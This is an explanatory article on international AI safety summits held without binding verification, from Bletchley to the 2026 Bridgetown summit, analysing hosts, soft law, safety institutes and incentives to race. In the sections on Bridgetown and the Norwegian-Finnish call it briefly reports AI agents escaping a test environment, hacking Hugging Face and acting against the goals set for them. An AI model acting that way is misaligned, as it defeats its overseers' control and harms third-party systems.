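# States as hosts of international AI safety talks without binding verification

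## What a convening state is, and what talks without verification are

On 23 November 2026 the United Nations and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, a meeting of governments, technology companies and scientists on the risks of artificial intelligence. Head Topics reported in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome but expected calls to action and pledges. At the close, the two hosts issued their own statement, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework against AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, called the statement a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

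States have held meetings of this kind since November 2023, when the United Kingdom brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park for the first in a series of AI summits. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one early aim was to give the study of extreme AI risks a firmer scientific basis. The series produced a panel of scientists who write the International AI Safety Report. Other governments have since started their own forums. The number of countries that mentioned AI in their UN General Assembly speeches rose from three in 2017 to close to 50 in 2025 and 135 in September 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

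Nearly all of these meetings have ended in declarations, calls and pledges that are not legally binding, and no outside body has the power to check whether the signatories keep them. People disagree about whether such talks do any good, partly because they use "host", "commitment" and "verification" to mean several different things.

### The host's job

A *convening state*, or host, is a government that calls, hosts or sponsors an international meeting and is responsible for its guest list, agenda and resulting text. Providing the venue does not by itself make a state a host. Switzerland co-convened the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in May 2024, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communication technologies, organised it with the support of 40 other UN bodies (ITU, *AI for Good Global Summit*, 2024). In June 2027 the Swiss government will be responsible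 for a whole summit.

A *co-host* formally shares the task of hosting, as South Korea and the United Kingdom did for the Seoul summit. It need not be a state; the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown summit. A *chair* presides over the sessions, gives speakers the floor and often sums up. The same people frequently do both jobs. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) calls Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-chairs of the meeting, while Gill described them as co-hosting it. A state can also co-chair a summit without hosting it, as India did at the Paris summit of February 2025, which France hosted.

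A *funder* pays for a meeting, or for the work that follows, and may have no say over the text. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a first target of about three billion dollars. A government that paid into it would finance part of what the Bridgetown hosts asked for without convening anything.

The *depositary* of a treaty keeps the original text, receives the ratifications and tells the parties who has joined. The work is clerical, and the law of treaties requires the depositary to be impartial. A declaration that nobody ratifies needs no depositary, only someone to keep the list of names. The President of the Republic of Finland does this for *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland launched in September 2026 and left open to leaders of other countries.

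Well before anyone arrives, the host sets the limits of the subject, decides whom to invite and at what rank, and draws up the programme. At Bridgetown, military uses of AI stayed off the agenda. The organisers in Barbados expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and the heads of several national testing bodies. Press reports of the number of participants range from about 150 to more than 250. Gill described two roundtables to Goldberg, one on managing risk, including evaluating models and learning from incidents, and one on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

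The host also chooses the form of the outcome, which determines whose consent the text needs. Any government that might sign a negotiated declaration can hold out for changes and still decline to sign. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement in Paris in 2025, while 61 states signed it, as tv3.lt reported in *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. A call open for signature gives leaders a finished text to sign or decline. A hosts' statement, the form chosen at Bridgetown, needs only the hosts' agreement.

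After the meeting, the host publishes the text, collects more signatures and looks for someone to continue the work. Gill called Bridgetown one step in a continuing process and pointed to three meetings in 2027 where governments might act on its ideas: a UN session in New York in May, the Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The organisers of those meetings have no obligation to take up the suggestion.

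The New York session is part of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which includes every UN member state. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution 79/325 as a platform within the UN for governments and other interested parties, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN convened all 193 member states for the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. Unlike at an invitation-only summit, a state has a seat because it belongs to the UN, whether or not it is home to any leading AI companies. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI.

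Responsibility for running the Dialogue is also more divided than for a national summit, and no single government answers for the result. The transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows the co-chairs at the opening with the President of the General Assembly and the heads of a joint secretariat, including those of ITU and of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The programme gave governments time to present their national approaches and lessons learned, followed by a moderated exchange in plenary.

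### Legal force, checking and penalties

An agreement may have legal force, outside verification, or penalties for violations. Each can exist without the other two, and much confusion about AI summits comes from treating them as the same thing.

A *non-binding text* is a declaration, call or pledge that creates no obligation under international law. A treaty creates one because the states that conclude it intend it to. They usually show this intent by writing that they "shall" do things, ratifying the text, and including a clause that fixes the date it takes effect. The AI summit texts lack these features. Some could not become treaties as they stand because companies have signed them, and a company cannot join a treaty between states. At Seoul, for example, sixteen developers, including Amazon, Google and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to ITU's *The Annual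 AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

*Verification* means that someone other than the party making a promise gathers evidence on whether that party is keeping it, and judges that evidence. A company's published report on its own safety work does not count, because the company both supplies the evidence and judges it. Testing a model counts only if a promise sets out what the result should be and someone independent decides whether the result meets that standard.

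France launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Developers who signed it promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, and the signatories agreed to collect the non-sensitive results in a public repository, as ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This could make a good deal of evidence public, but the reported terms do not give anyone the job of judging whether a signatory has kept its promises.

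Most of this checking would apply to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier when ministers met at Bletchley no longer are, so a promise about frontier AI covers a different set of models each year, and a checker would have to keep deciding which ones. Gill also objects that the term is too narrow. In his view, risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

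The bodies most likely to do the checking already exist. An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name (the British one is now the AI Security Institute). These institutes depend heavily on access to companies' systems. At Bletchley, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that AI companies would give governments early access, but he offered few details, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*. If access depends on a company's consent, an institute can gather evidence only while that consent lasts. Governments also differ greatly in their capacity to check. Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Such teams handle computer emergencies and do not test AI models, but the figures suggest that few governments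 could do their own checking.

*Enforcement* means penalizing a party found to have broken its promise. Without verification, a penalty rests on an accusation. The French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call contained neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron later argued in a video message to Bridgetown that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the call's principles, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Taken literally, his proposal would penalize companies that refused to sign, but not those that signed and then broke their promises.

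Older agreements in other fields combine the three properties in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all three. Its parties have a legal duty to destroy their stocks, international inspectors check that they do, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons. The Paris Agreement on climate change has legal force and checking but no penalties. Its parties must report on their emissions and outside experts review the reports, but the committee that deals with lapses has to work in a non-punitive way. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, legally bars its parties from developing or keeping biological weapons, but no inspectorate checks whether they obey.

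Verification under agreements that are not legally binding is rarer, but it exists. In the Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, European and North American governments agreed to exchange data on their armed forces and admit one another's inspectors. The document is a political commitment, not a treaty, but foreign officers have visited the bases and compared what they saw with the declarations. The US government also described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked compliance with that deal, and a separate, binding UN Security Council resolution provided for the return of sanctions. Gill similarly hopes the framework under discussion at Bridgetown will provide "independent and credible oversight" without being a treaty or a regulation.

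Most of the AI texts have none of the three properties. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is typical. Eighty-six countries signed it, including the United States and China, and it listed voluntary initiatives without concrete commitments to regulate, as Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The leaders behind the Norwegian-Finnish call asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", but their text creates no testing regime and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

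The United States and China have used even looser arrangements. Their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September 2026 they agreed to start a new dialogue and to set up an *incident channel*, a line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The channel is useful in a crisis, but it does not provide verification, because either government can withhold a warning. The public account of the understanding on military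 AI that followed in Shenzhen in November comes from the American side, in remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The main meetings and texts from 2023 to November 2026 were these:

| Date and place | Host | Participants | Form of the text | Provision for checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
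| November 2023, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28 states, the EU and AI companies | Declaration | None in the declaration; companies promised early access | Perrigo |
| May 2024, Geneva | United States and China | Officials of both governments | Talks only | None | Asia Society |
| May 2024, Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | Governments and AI companies | Declaration; commitments by 16 developers | No outside checker | ITU |
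| February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | 61 signatory states, without the US and the UK | Statement | None | tv3.lt |
| February 2026, New Delhi | India | 86 signatory countries, including the US and China | Declaration | None | Khaleej Times |
| July 2026, Geneva (Global Dialogue) | United Nations | All 193 member states | Exchange of views | None | Brookings |
| 21 September 2026 (no meeting) | Norway and Finland | 22 leaders at launch; later 32 states and the European Commission | Call | Asks UN members to explore a body for it | President of the Republic of Finland; Head Topics |
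| September 2026, Washington | United States | United States and China | Separate statements by the two governments | None; incident channel only | The Korea Times |
| 9 November 2026, Paris and online | France | About 50, including seven companies | Call | Independent tests of models; no judge of compliance | ABC Color |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | China | United States and China | Understanding, as Bessent described it | None reported | AsiaOne |
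| 23 November 2026, Bridgetown | Barbados and United Nations | 150 to 250, by different reports | Hosts' call | Asks for independent testing; creates none | Berliner Zeitung |

Some people see international AI safety talks without binding verification as a step towards binding rules, some as a weak substitute for them, and others as the most that states should attempt. They disagree about what governments want from hosting, how much a host can influence what the guests agree to, what can be learned from arms control and nonproliferation about promises with and without inspection, and how significant the talks' measured results are.

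## The case for talking first and binding later

People who defend the summits as a first step want something stronger than declarations. They think the leading governments will not accept strict limits on AI yet, but that regular talks can bring such limits closer. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, made this case shortly before the Paris summit in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They wrote that the summit series had moved fast on difficult questions, "potentially saving years compared to traditional institution-building processes". They also considered it the only AI forum that had involved both the United States and China from the start.

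They also advised governments and companies to show first that they were keeping their existing promises. Later summits could take up more ambitious promises that were not yet politically possible. Asking for too much too soon might drive participants away, especially while a new administration was taking over in Washington.

In *The AI Summit Series*, also for GovAI, Velasco valued the meetings mainly because they give the companies that build advanced models a larger role than other international forums do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, applied a lower standard. After the New Delhi summit, he called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was to have any at all, Dawn (2026) reported.

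### Why start with a text that binds nobody

The theory behind this view predates the AI summits. Lawyers often call treaties hard law and non-binding norms soft law, but in 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated the difference as a matter of degree. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts their definition, under which a rule is hard if it legally binds the parties, says precisely what they must do, and gives a third party the authority to interpret and apply it. A rule becomes softer as any of these weakens, so even a treaty can be soft if its wording lets each party decide what it requires. The Bletchley declaration is soft in all three ways, and its signatories affirmed only that they would build "respective risk-based policies".

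One reason states often prefer soft law, according to Abbott and Snidal, is that it is easier to negotiate. Governments argue less over wording that no court will apply, and they do not have to take the text through a legislature. Rishi Sunak announced his plan for a summit in June 2023 and had a declaration from 28 states and the EU by November. Talks on autonomous weapons, where many states want a treaty, have gone far more slowly. They began in 2014, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, whom Goldberg interviewed in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Berliner Zeitung reported that, shortly before the Bridgetown summit, the negotiators extended them to 2028.

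Legal form explains only part of the difference, however. A UN group of government experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Bletchley was quick partly because the host invited few states and asked them to agree to very little. The framework that António Guterres wants within a year would have to satisfy many more governments, so it would lose much of that advantage.

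The sovereignty argument fits better. A non-binding text leaves a government free to change course, which matters most where it sees its own security or economic lead at stake. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the Trump administration "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). The United States still signed the New Delhi declaration, though it would hardly have signed a treaty. The theory predicts this, but the signature also suggests that the declaration required little. A year earlier, in Paris, the same administration had refused an equally non-binding text, so preserving a government's sovereignty does not guarantee its agreement.

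Of the reasons for talking first, uncertainty is the one people most often connect with AI. Governments cannot foresee what models will do in two years, and soft law lets them learn before they commit. Shaffer and Pollack cite scholars who find hard law especially troublesome when it assumes fixed conditions and the facts keep changing. They also note, however, that hard law can cope with uncertainty by creating a body that interprets and develops the rules over time. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested something similar when he told the UN in September 2026 that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the idea to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions for later action. Uncertainty is therefore a strong argument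 against detailed rules for AI, but a much weaker one against a legal obligation to keep developing them.

Governments can also revise a non-binding text easily, but this helps only if somebody makes sure the old promises are kept in the new text. So far, hosts have used this freedom more to widen the subject than to tighten the earlier text. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris had five tracks, including one on the future of work. Velasco feared that declarations on different subjects would pile up until they became hard to track. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil society proposal from the same weeks, suggested permanent staff and a central record of decisions because no institution supports the summit series.

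Companies can sign a non-binding text, which matters more for AI than for most subjects of diplomacy because private developers hold the models and most of the evidence about them. Velasco argued that the safety commitments companies made at Seoul could not have come out of the G7 or the G20, where states deal mainly with one another.

The theory also gives states a reason to make binding commitments early. According to Shaffer and Pollack, states tend to choose hard law where cooperation would bring great benefits and a partner could do serious damage by cheating, because breaking a legal promise has worse consequences. Frontier AI looks like such a case. A government that held back its own developers because it trusted a rival's unverified promise might fall behind. Dennis and colleagues answer that nobody could get a legally binding promise in early 2025, and that a failed attempt might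 have ended the meetings.

### How a meeting might lead to a rule

If talks lead to obligations, they probably do so through what happens around them, since a declaration does not become law just because time passes. Defenders of the summits describe four mechanisms.

Summits can give governments a shared account of the risks, which they need before they can agree on what to forbid. A summit can ask scientists from many countries to review the evidence, and officials can then debate the findings before they debate rules. Later negotiators can start from the review instead of reopening the debate about risks. Gill made the same point in New Delhi, telling ANI that policy needs independent and neutral assessments of the technology (*AI governance needs global guardrails*).

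Opinion at the UN has moved. Dwan told Goldberg that when she helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a pretext for denying them access to AI, much as they saw nuclear nonproliferation. She now sees a growing consensus on safety and risk management. It is hard to tell how far the talks caused this. When Goldberg asked Gill what had prompted the Bridgetown summit, he named incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He did not mention a scientific report.

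Common terms and tests take longer to produce. If two national institutes test the same model and reach different conclusions, nobody can tell whether the model behaved differently or the institutes measured different things, unless they used the same definitions and tasks. Institutes that agree on methods can compare results, and a later rule can then refer to a test that several governments already know how to run. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call said they would work towards a standard format for risk assessments so that readers could compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. At a session in New Delhi, Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, described a common format for reporting AI incidents. That format could evolve into an international response centre,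 according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, in which case soft law would have grown into an institution. For now, governments, companies and research bodies increasingly develop their own methods, as Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* warned in July 2026.

When a host announces a summit date, leaders and company heads need something to present by then, and their staff can use the deadline to force decisions that would otherwise wait. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris. In November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, GovAI and the British institute held a conference where companies reported on their progress. But a deadline can just as easily produce an announcement with little behind it, and the summits have moved further apart. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul and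 nine between Seoul and Paris, an interval that Dennis and colleagues thought might suit the pace of the technology. New Delhi came a year after Paris, and the Swiss summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi. Guterres has set governments a new deadline of one year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, as dpa-AFX noted, and his successor will have to decide whether to hold them to it.

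Finally, officials who prepare a summit get to know one another. They learn who in another government can make decisions and what that government will never accept, and they can keep using those contacts after the summit. Anne Bouverot, who helped lead the preparations for the Paris summit, met officials and academics in Beijing three months beforehand. Dennis and colleagues considered such early visits important because China's diplomatic bureaucracy needs more notice than most. They also wrote that China regards the summit series, unlike the G7 or the OECD, as a forum it helped found. However, these contacts depend on the people and policies behind them. After the change of administration in 2025, the US government scrapped plans to send members of its AI safety institute to Paris.

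### What came out of Bletchley

The main evidence for this view is a set of institutions that date from the first summit or soon after. Velasco, Dennis and colleagues, and *The AI Action Summit and beyond* all count the AI safety institutes among the summit series' main achievements. Each institution needs a separate look, since some were already under way before the summit invitations went out.

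Britain would almost certainly have had an institute without the summit. Its government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, two months before Sunak announced the summit, with an initial budget of £100 million. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and kept its head, Ian Hogarth. The American institute also had domestic origins. The government announced it the same week President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and placed it in an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The summit probably affected the institutes' timing and name more than their substance. Singapore gave the name to a research centre it had opened in 2022.

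The influence of the summits is easier to see in the countries that came later. Japan opened an institute in February 2024. South Korea announced one in May, when it co-hosted the Seoul summit, and opened it in November, the same month Canada opened its own. Australia followed a year later with a budget of about 30 million Australian dollars over four years. These governments had a model to copy and a group to join. The EU's AI Office is the strongest member of that group, since it can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their global turnover. Those powers come from ordinary legislation, the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before the summits began.

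By 2026 the British and American institutes were testing frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, calls this routine and asks why 191 other states should go without the same assurance. Both institutes have changed in character. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Commerce Department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in October 2026. Its technical work could still support an international agreement, but its government has also told it to help resist some of the rules such an agreement might contain.

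Of the summits' results, the network of AI safety institutes probably depended most on the summits themselves. Governments agreed to create it at Seoul, and its ten founding members included the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Britain and the United States had already arranged in April 2024 to test models together, and that arrangement did not depend on a wider group. Without the summits, a few more pairs of countries might have made similar deals, but a standing body of ten seems less likely. In July 2025 the network's members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's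 Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) counts it among the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summit series. The network works to improve evaluation methods and does not judge whether a company or a government has kept a promise.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley to give their discussions a scientific basis. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it with British funding. They review research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how developers might reduce that harm, but they do not recommend policies.

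A similar report would probably have appeared eventually without Bletchley. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which grew out of a 2024 proposal by an advisory board Guterres set up. The 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published its first assessment in July 2026. Bletchley thus gave governments a joint scientific review about two years earlier than the UN would have, and gave Bengio practice in leading one. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, worries that scientific efforts have run in isolation and wants the UN to connect them. Several competing reviews would weaken the claim that governments share one account of the risks.

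### Gill's framework

Gill wants governments to go beyond reports and joint tests without first agreeing on a single set of rules. He told Goldberg that the framework under discussion at Bridgetown was "not uniform global regulation". Goldberg added that no overarching treaty was on the table, and Gill did not contradict him. Under Gill's scheme, each country would choose its own rules, but all would use the same terms, run comparable evaluations and share what they learned from serious incidents and near misses. Countries would also build up their own capacity to test AI, and would plan for any remaining risks, for instance through insurance.

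His argument rests on how much countries differ. A state with frontier developers can regulate them directly, while a state that imports their models or adapts open-source ones cannot. Both can still use the same definition of a serious incident and read the same test results. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres described the idea similarly when he opened the summit and stressed that countries need to be able to test systems in their local contexts. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he said at the close that openness about near misses would spare countries from facing the same dangers alone.

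The independent oversight that Gill hopes for is the hard part. When he described the framework, he did not say who would carry out that oversight or what would happen to a government that failed a review. Mia Mottley, one of the summit's hosts, was less patient with voluntary methods. She said at Bridgetown that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power, dpa-AFX reported. She also wants buyers such as Barbados to have the right, as a condition of purchase, to switch off an AI system they have bought. A small state could write that into its contracts without waiting for the UN, if a company was still willing to sell.

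A framework can acquire real force without a treaty. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* recommends the Financial Action Task Force as a model. Governments set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its standards are recommendations, not treaty law, but its members review one another's compliance, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which can make it harder for banks there to do business abroad. The system works because the largest economies back it and can make exclusion expensive. Gill's framework does not yet have that backing.

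### What the view has to show

Useful institutions alone do not prove that binding rules will follow. Dennis and colleagues hoped for "more durable global frameworks", and Gill speaks of practical cooperation, but neither promised a treaty. To defend the talks as a step towards binding rules, one has to show that early talks make later obligations more likely. Evidence for this could be a law or agreement that adopted the network's tests, or a government that accepted an obligation after first trying it out as a voluntary promise. A treaty signed after a decade of summits would be weaker evidence and would not be enough, because a serious accident might have produced the same treaty sooner.

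There are precedents for a step-by-step approach. The Helsinki process of the 1970s began with political promises between East and West, and inspections came later. Shaffer and Pollack describe other routes to stronger cooperation, such as starting with a general but binding framework and adding detail, as Singapore's proposal would. But in their account, soft law tends to build towards hard law when the powerful states agree on what they want. When those states disagree, each tends to promote the rules and forums that suit it and use them to counter the others.

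The condition is far from met on AI. The United States and China have both signed declarations and agreed to talk to each other, but neither signed the call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026. Abbott and Snidal did not expect every soft agreement to become binding, and thought soft law was often preferable in its own right. The 11 cybersecurity norms of 2015 now have a permanent UN forum but are still voluntary.

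## The case that talks without verification change little

Critics of talks without verification object that a promise leaves governments and companies with the same reasons to race, that talks can take the place of laws governments could enforce now, and that talks use up time while AI systems become more capable. All three objections are relevant to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Norway and Finland launched in September 2026, even though its signatories went further than the summit declarations by asking for verification.

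### What the Norwegian-Finnish call asks for

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, published the call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to concerns from people in AI companies about their increasingly capable systems, Anews reported. The signatories also cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

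The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would "enable verification", set standards and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work under binding agreements. The signatories' call is non-binding, and they do not ask developers to slow down.

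The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 first signatories. One is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The other 21 come from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The European countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. Leaders from Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed, and so did the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, probably because it counts Finland twice.

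The governments that did not sign included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days before the launch, President Donald Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

Support grew over the autumn. On 28 October Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to Norwegian government figures cited in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported that experts from interested states would then look at ways to make AI safer and at possible international mechanisms. Head Topics later separately counted the signatories as 32 states and the European Commission.

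### Why a promise may not change the incentive to race

A small example from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how a sincere-sounding promise can fail. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Each cell gives state A's score, then state B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
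| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better by one point in both cases, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and score 1 each, although each would score 3 if both restrained.

A promise of restraint does not change these payoffs. Even if B promises restraint and A believes it completely, A expects 4 from racing and 3 from restraint, so it still races. Trust does not help, because the more A trusts B, the surer it can be of winning the race alone.

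The result changes if racing alone brings 2 points instead of 4. A government might score it that low if it feared losing control of the system it was hurrying to build, or if it expected rivals to copy the system within months. A now does better to restrain if B restrains, scoring 3 instead of 2, but still does better to race if B races, scoring 1 instead of 0. Its best choice therefore depends on the probability p that it assigns to B restraining. On average, restraint brings A 3p and racing brings it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half.

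Under these scores, talks can change a government's choice even without inspections. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of the other showing restraint expects a score of 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. If talks raise its estimate to 60 per cent, it expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains. Officials getting to know one another while preparing a summit could plausibly cause a shift of that size, though a broken promise could reverse it just as fast.

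Much therefore depends on which set of scores governments believe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI. If they are right, racing alone is worth far less than 4. But they judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The objection that talks cannot affect incentives overlooks the possibility that shared scientific reviews, such as the one governments commissioned at Bletchley, could change that view and so reduce the temptation to race.

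Even so, Scher and colleagues would not rely on trust. They expect each government to assume the other is hiding computer chips, and they think this suspicion could undo an agreement both wanted.

Verification can sustain mutual restraint even when racing alone brings 4. Let d be the probability that a state that races is detected, and F the penalty it then faces. Racing against a state that shows restraint brings 4 − dF on average, while restraint brings 3, so mutual restraint holds when dF is at least 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the chance of detection is one in two, but the penalty must be 10 if the chance is one in ten. If either d or F is zero, increasing the other has no effect, and most of the AI texts since 2023 provide for neither inspectors nor penalties.

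If the two states face the same choice every year, they can penalize violations without a court, because each can respond to the other's violation by racing the following year. That threat also depends on detecting the violation, and it does not deter a state that could win for good by racing alone for one year.

All these scores are invented. The example treats each state as a single player, but private companies build the models, compete with one another domestically and may resist what their government has promised abroad. It also includes only two states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without holding others back, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. The table also assumes that everyone can tell restraint from racing, which no inspector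 could do with promises as vague as those made at Bletchley.

### Laws that governments could enforce now

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, raised a different objection when the Norwegian-Finnish call appeared. He welcomed the wish to protect society but said politicians had misread the problem, because they were losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He said the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking and by holding developers liable. According to cash.ch, he said the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

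The EU does have some of the powers he has in mind. Under its AI Act, developers must keep checking their models for dangers and report what they find, and the Commission can bar a model from the European market. But the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would have cost OpenAI slightly less than 400 million euros on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The limit reaches one billion euros only for companies with a turnover of more than 33 billion.

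As of mid-2026, California and New York were the only US jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers, according to Just Security (2026). Both states require companies to disclose what their models can do, but neither lets regulators halt a release, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The remaining option is hacking law, which legislators wrote with human intruders in mind. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, told ZDFheute that when an AI agent carries out an attack, it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable.

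Some lawyers and academics want to settle that question without waiting for diplomats. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, according to Heute's *Haftstrafe für KI-Bosse?*. In the same article, Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics in Hamburg, proposes prison terms for the heads of AI companies because she thinks fines no longer deter firms with record revenues.

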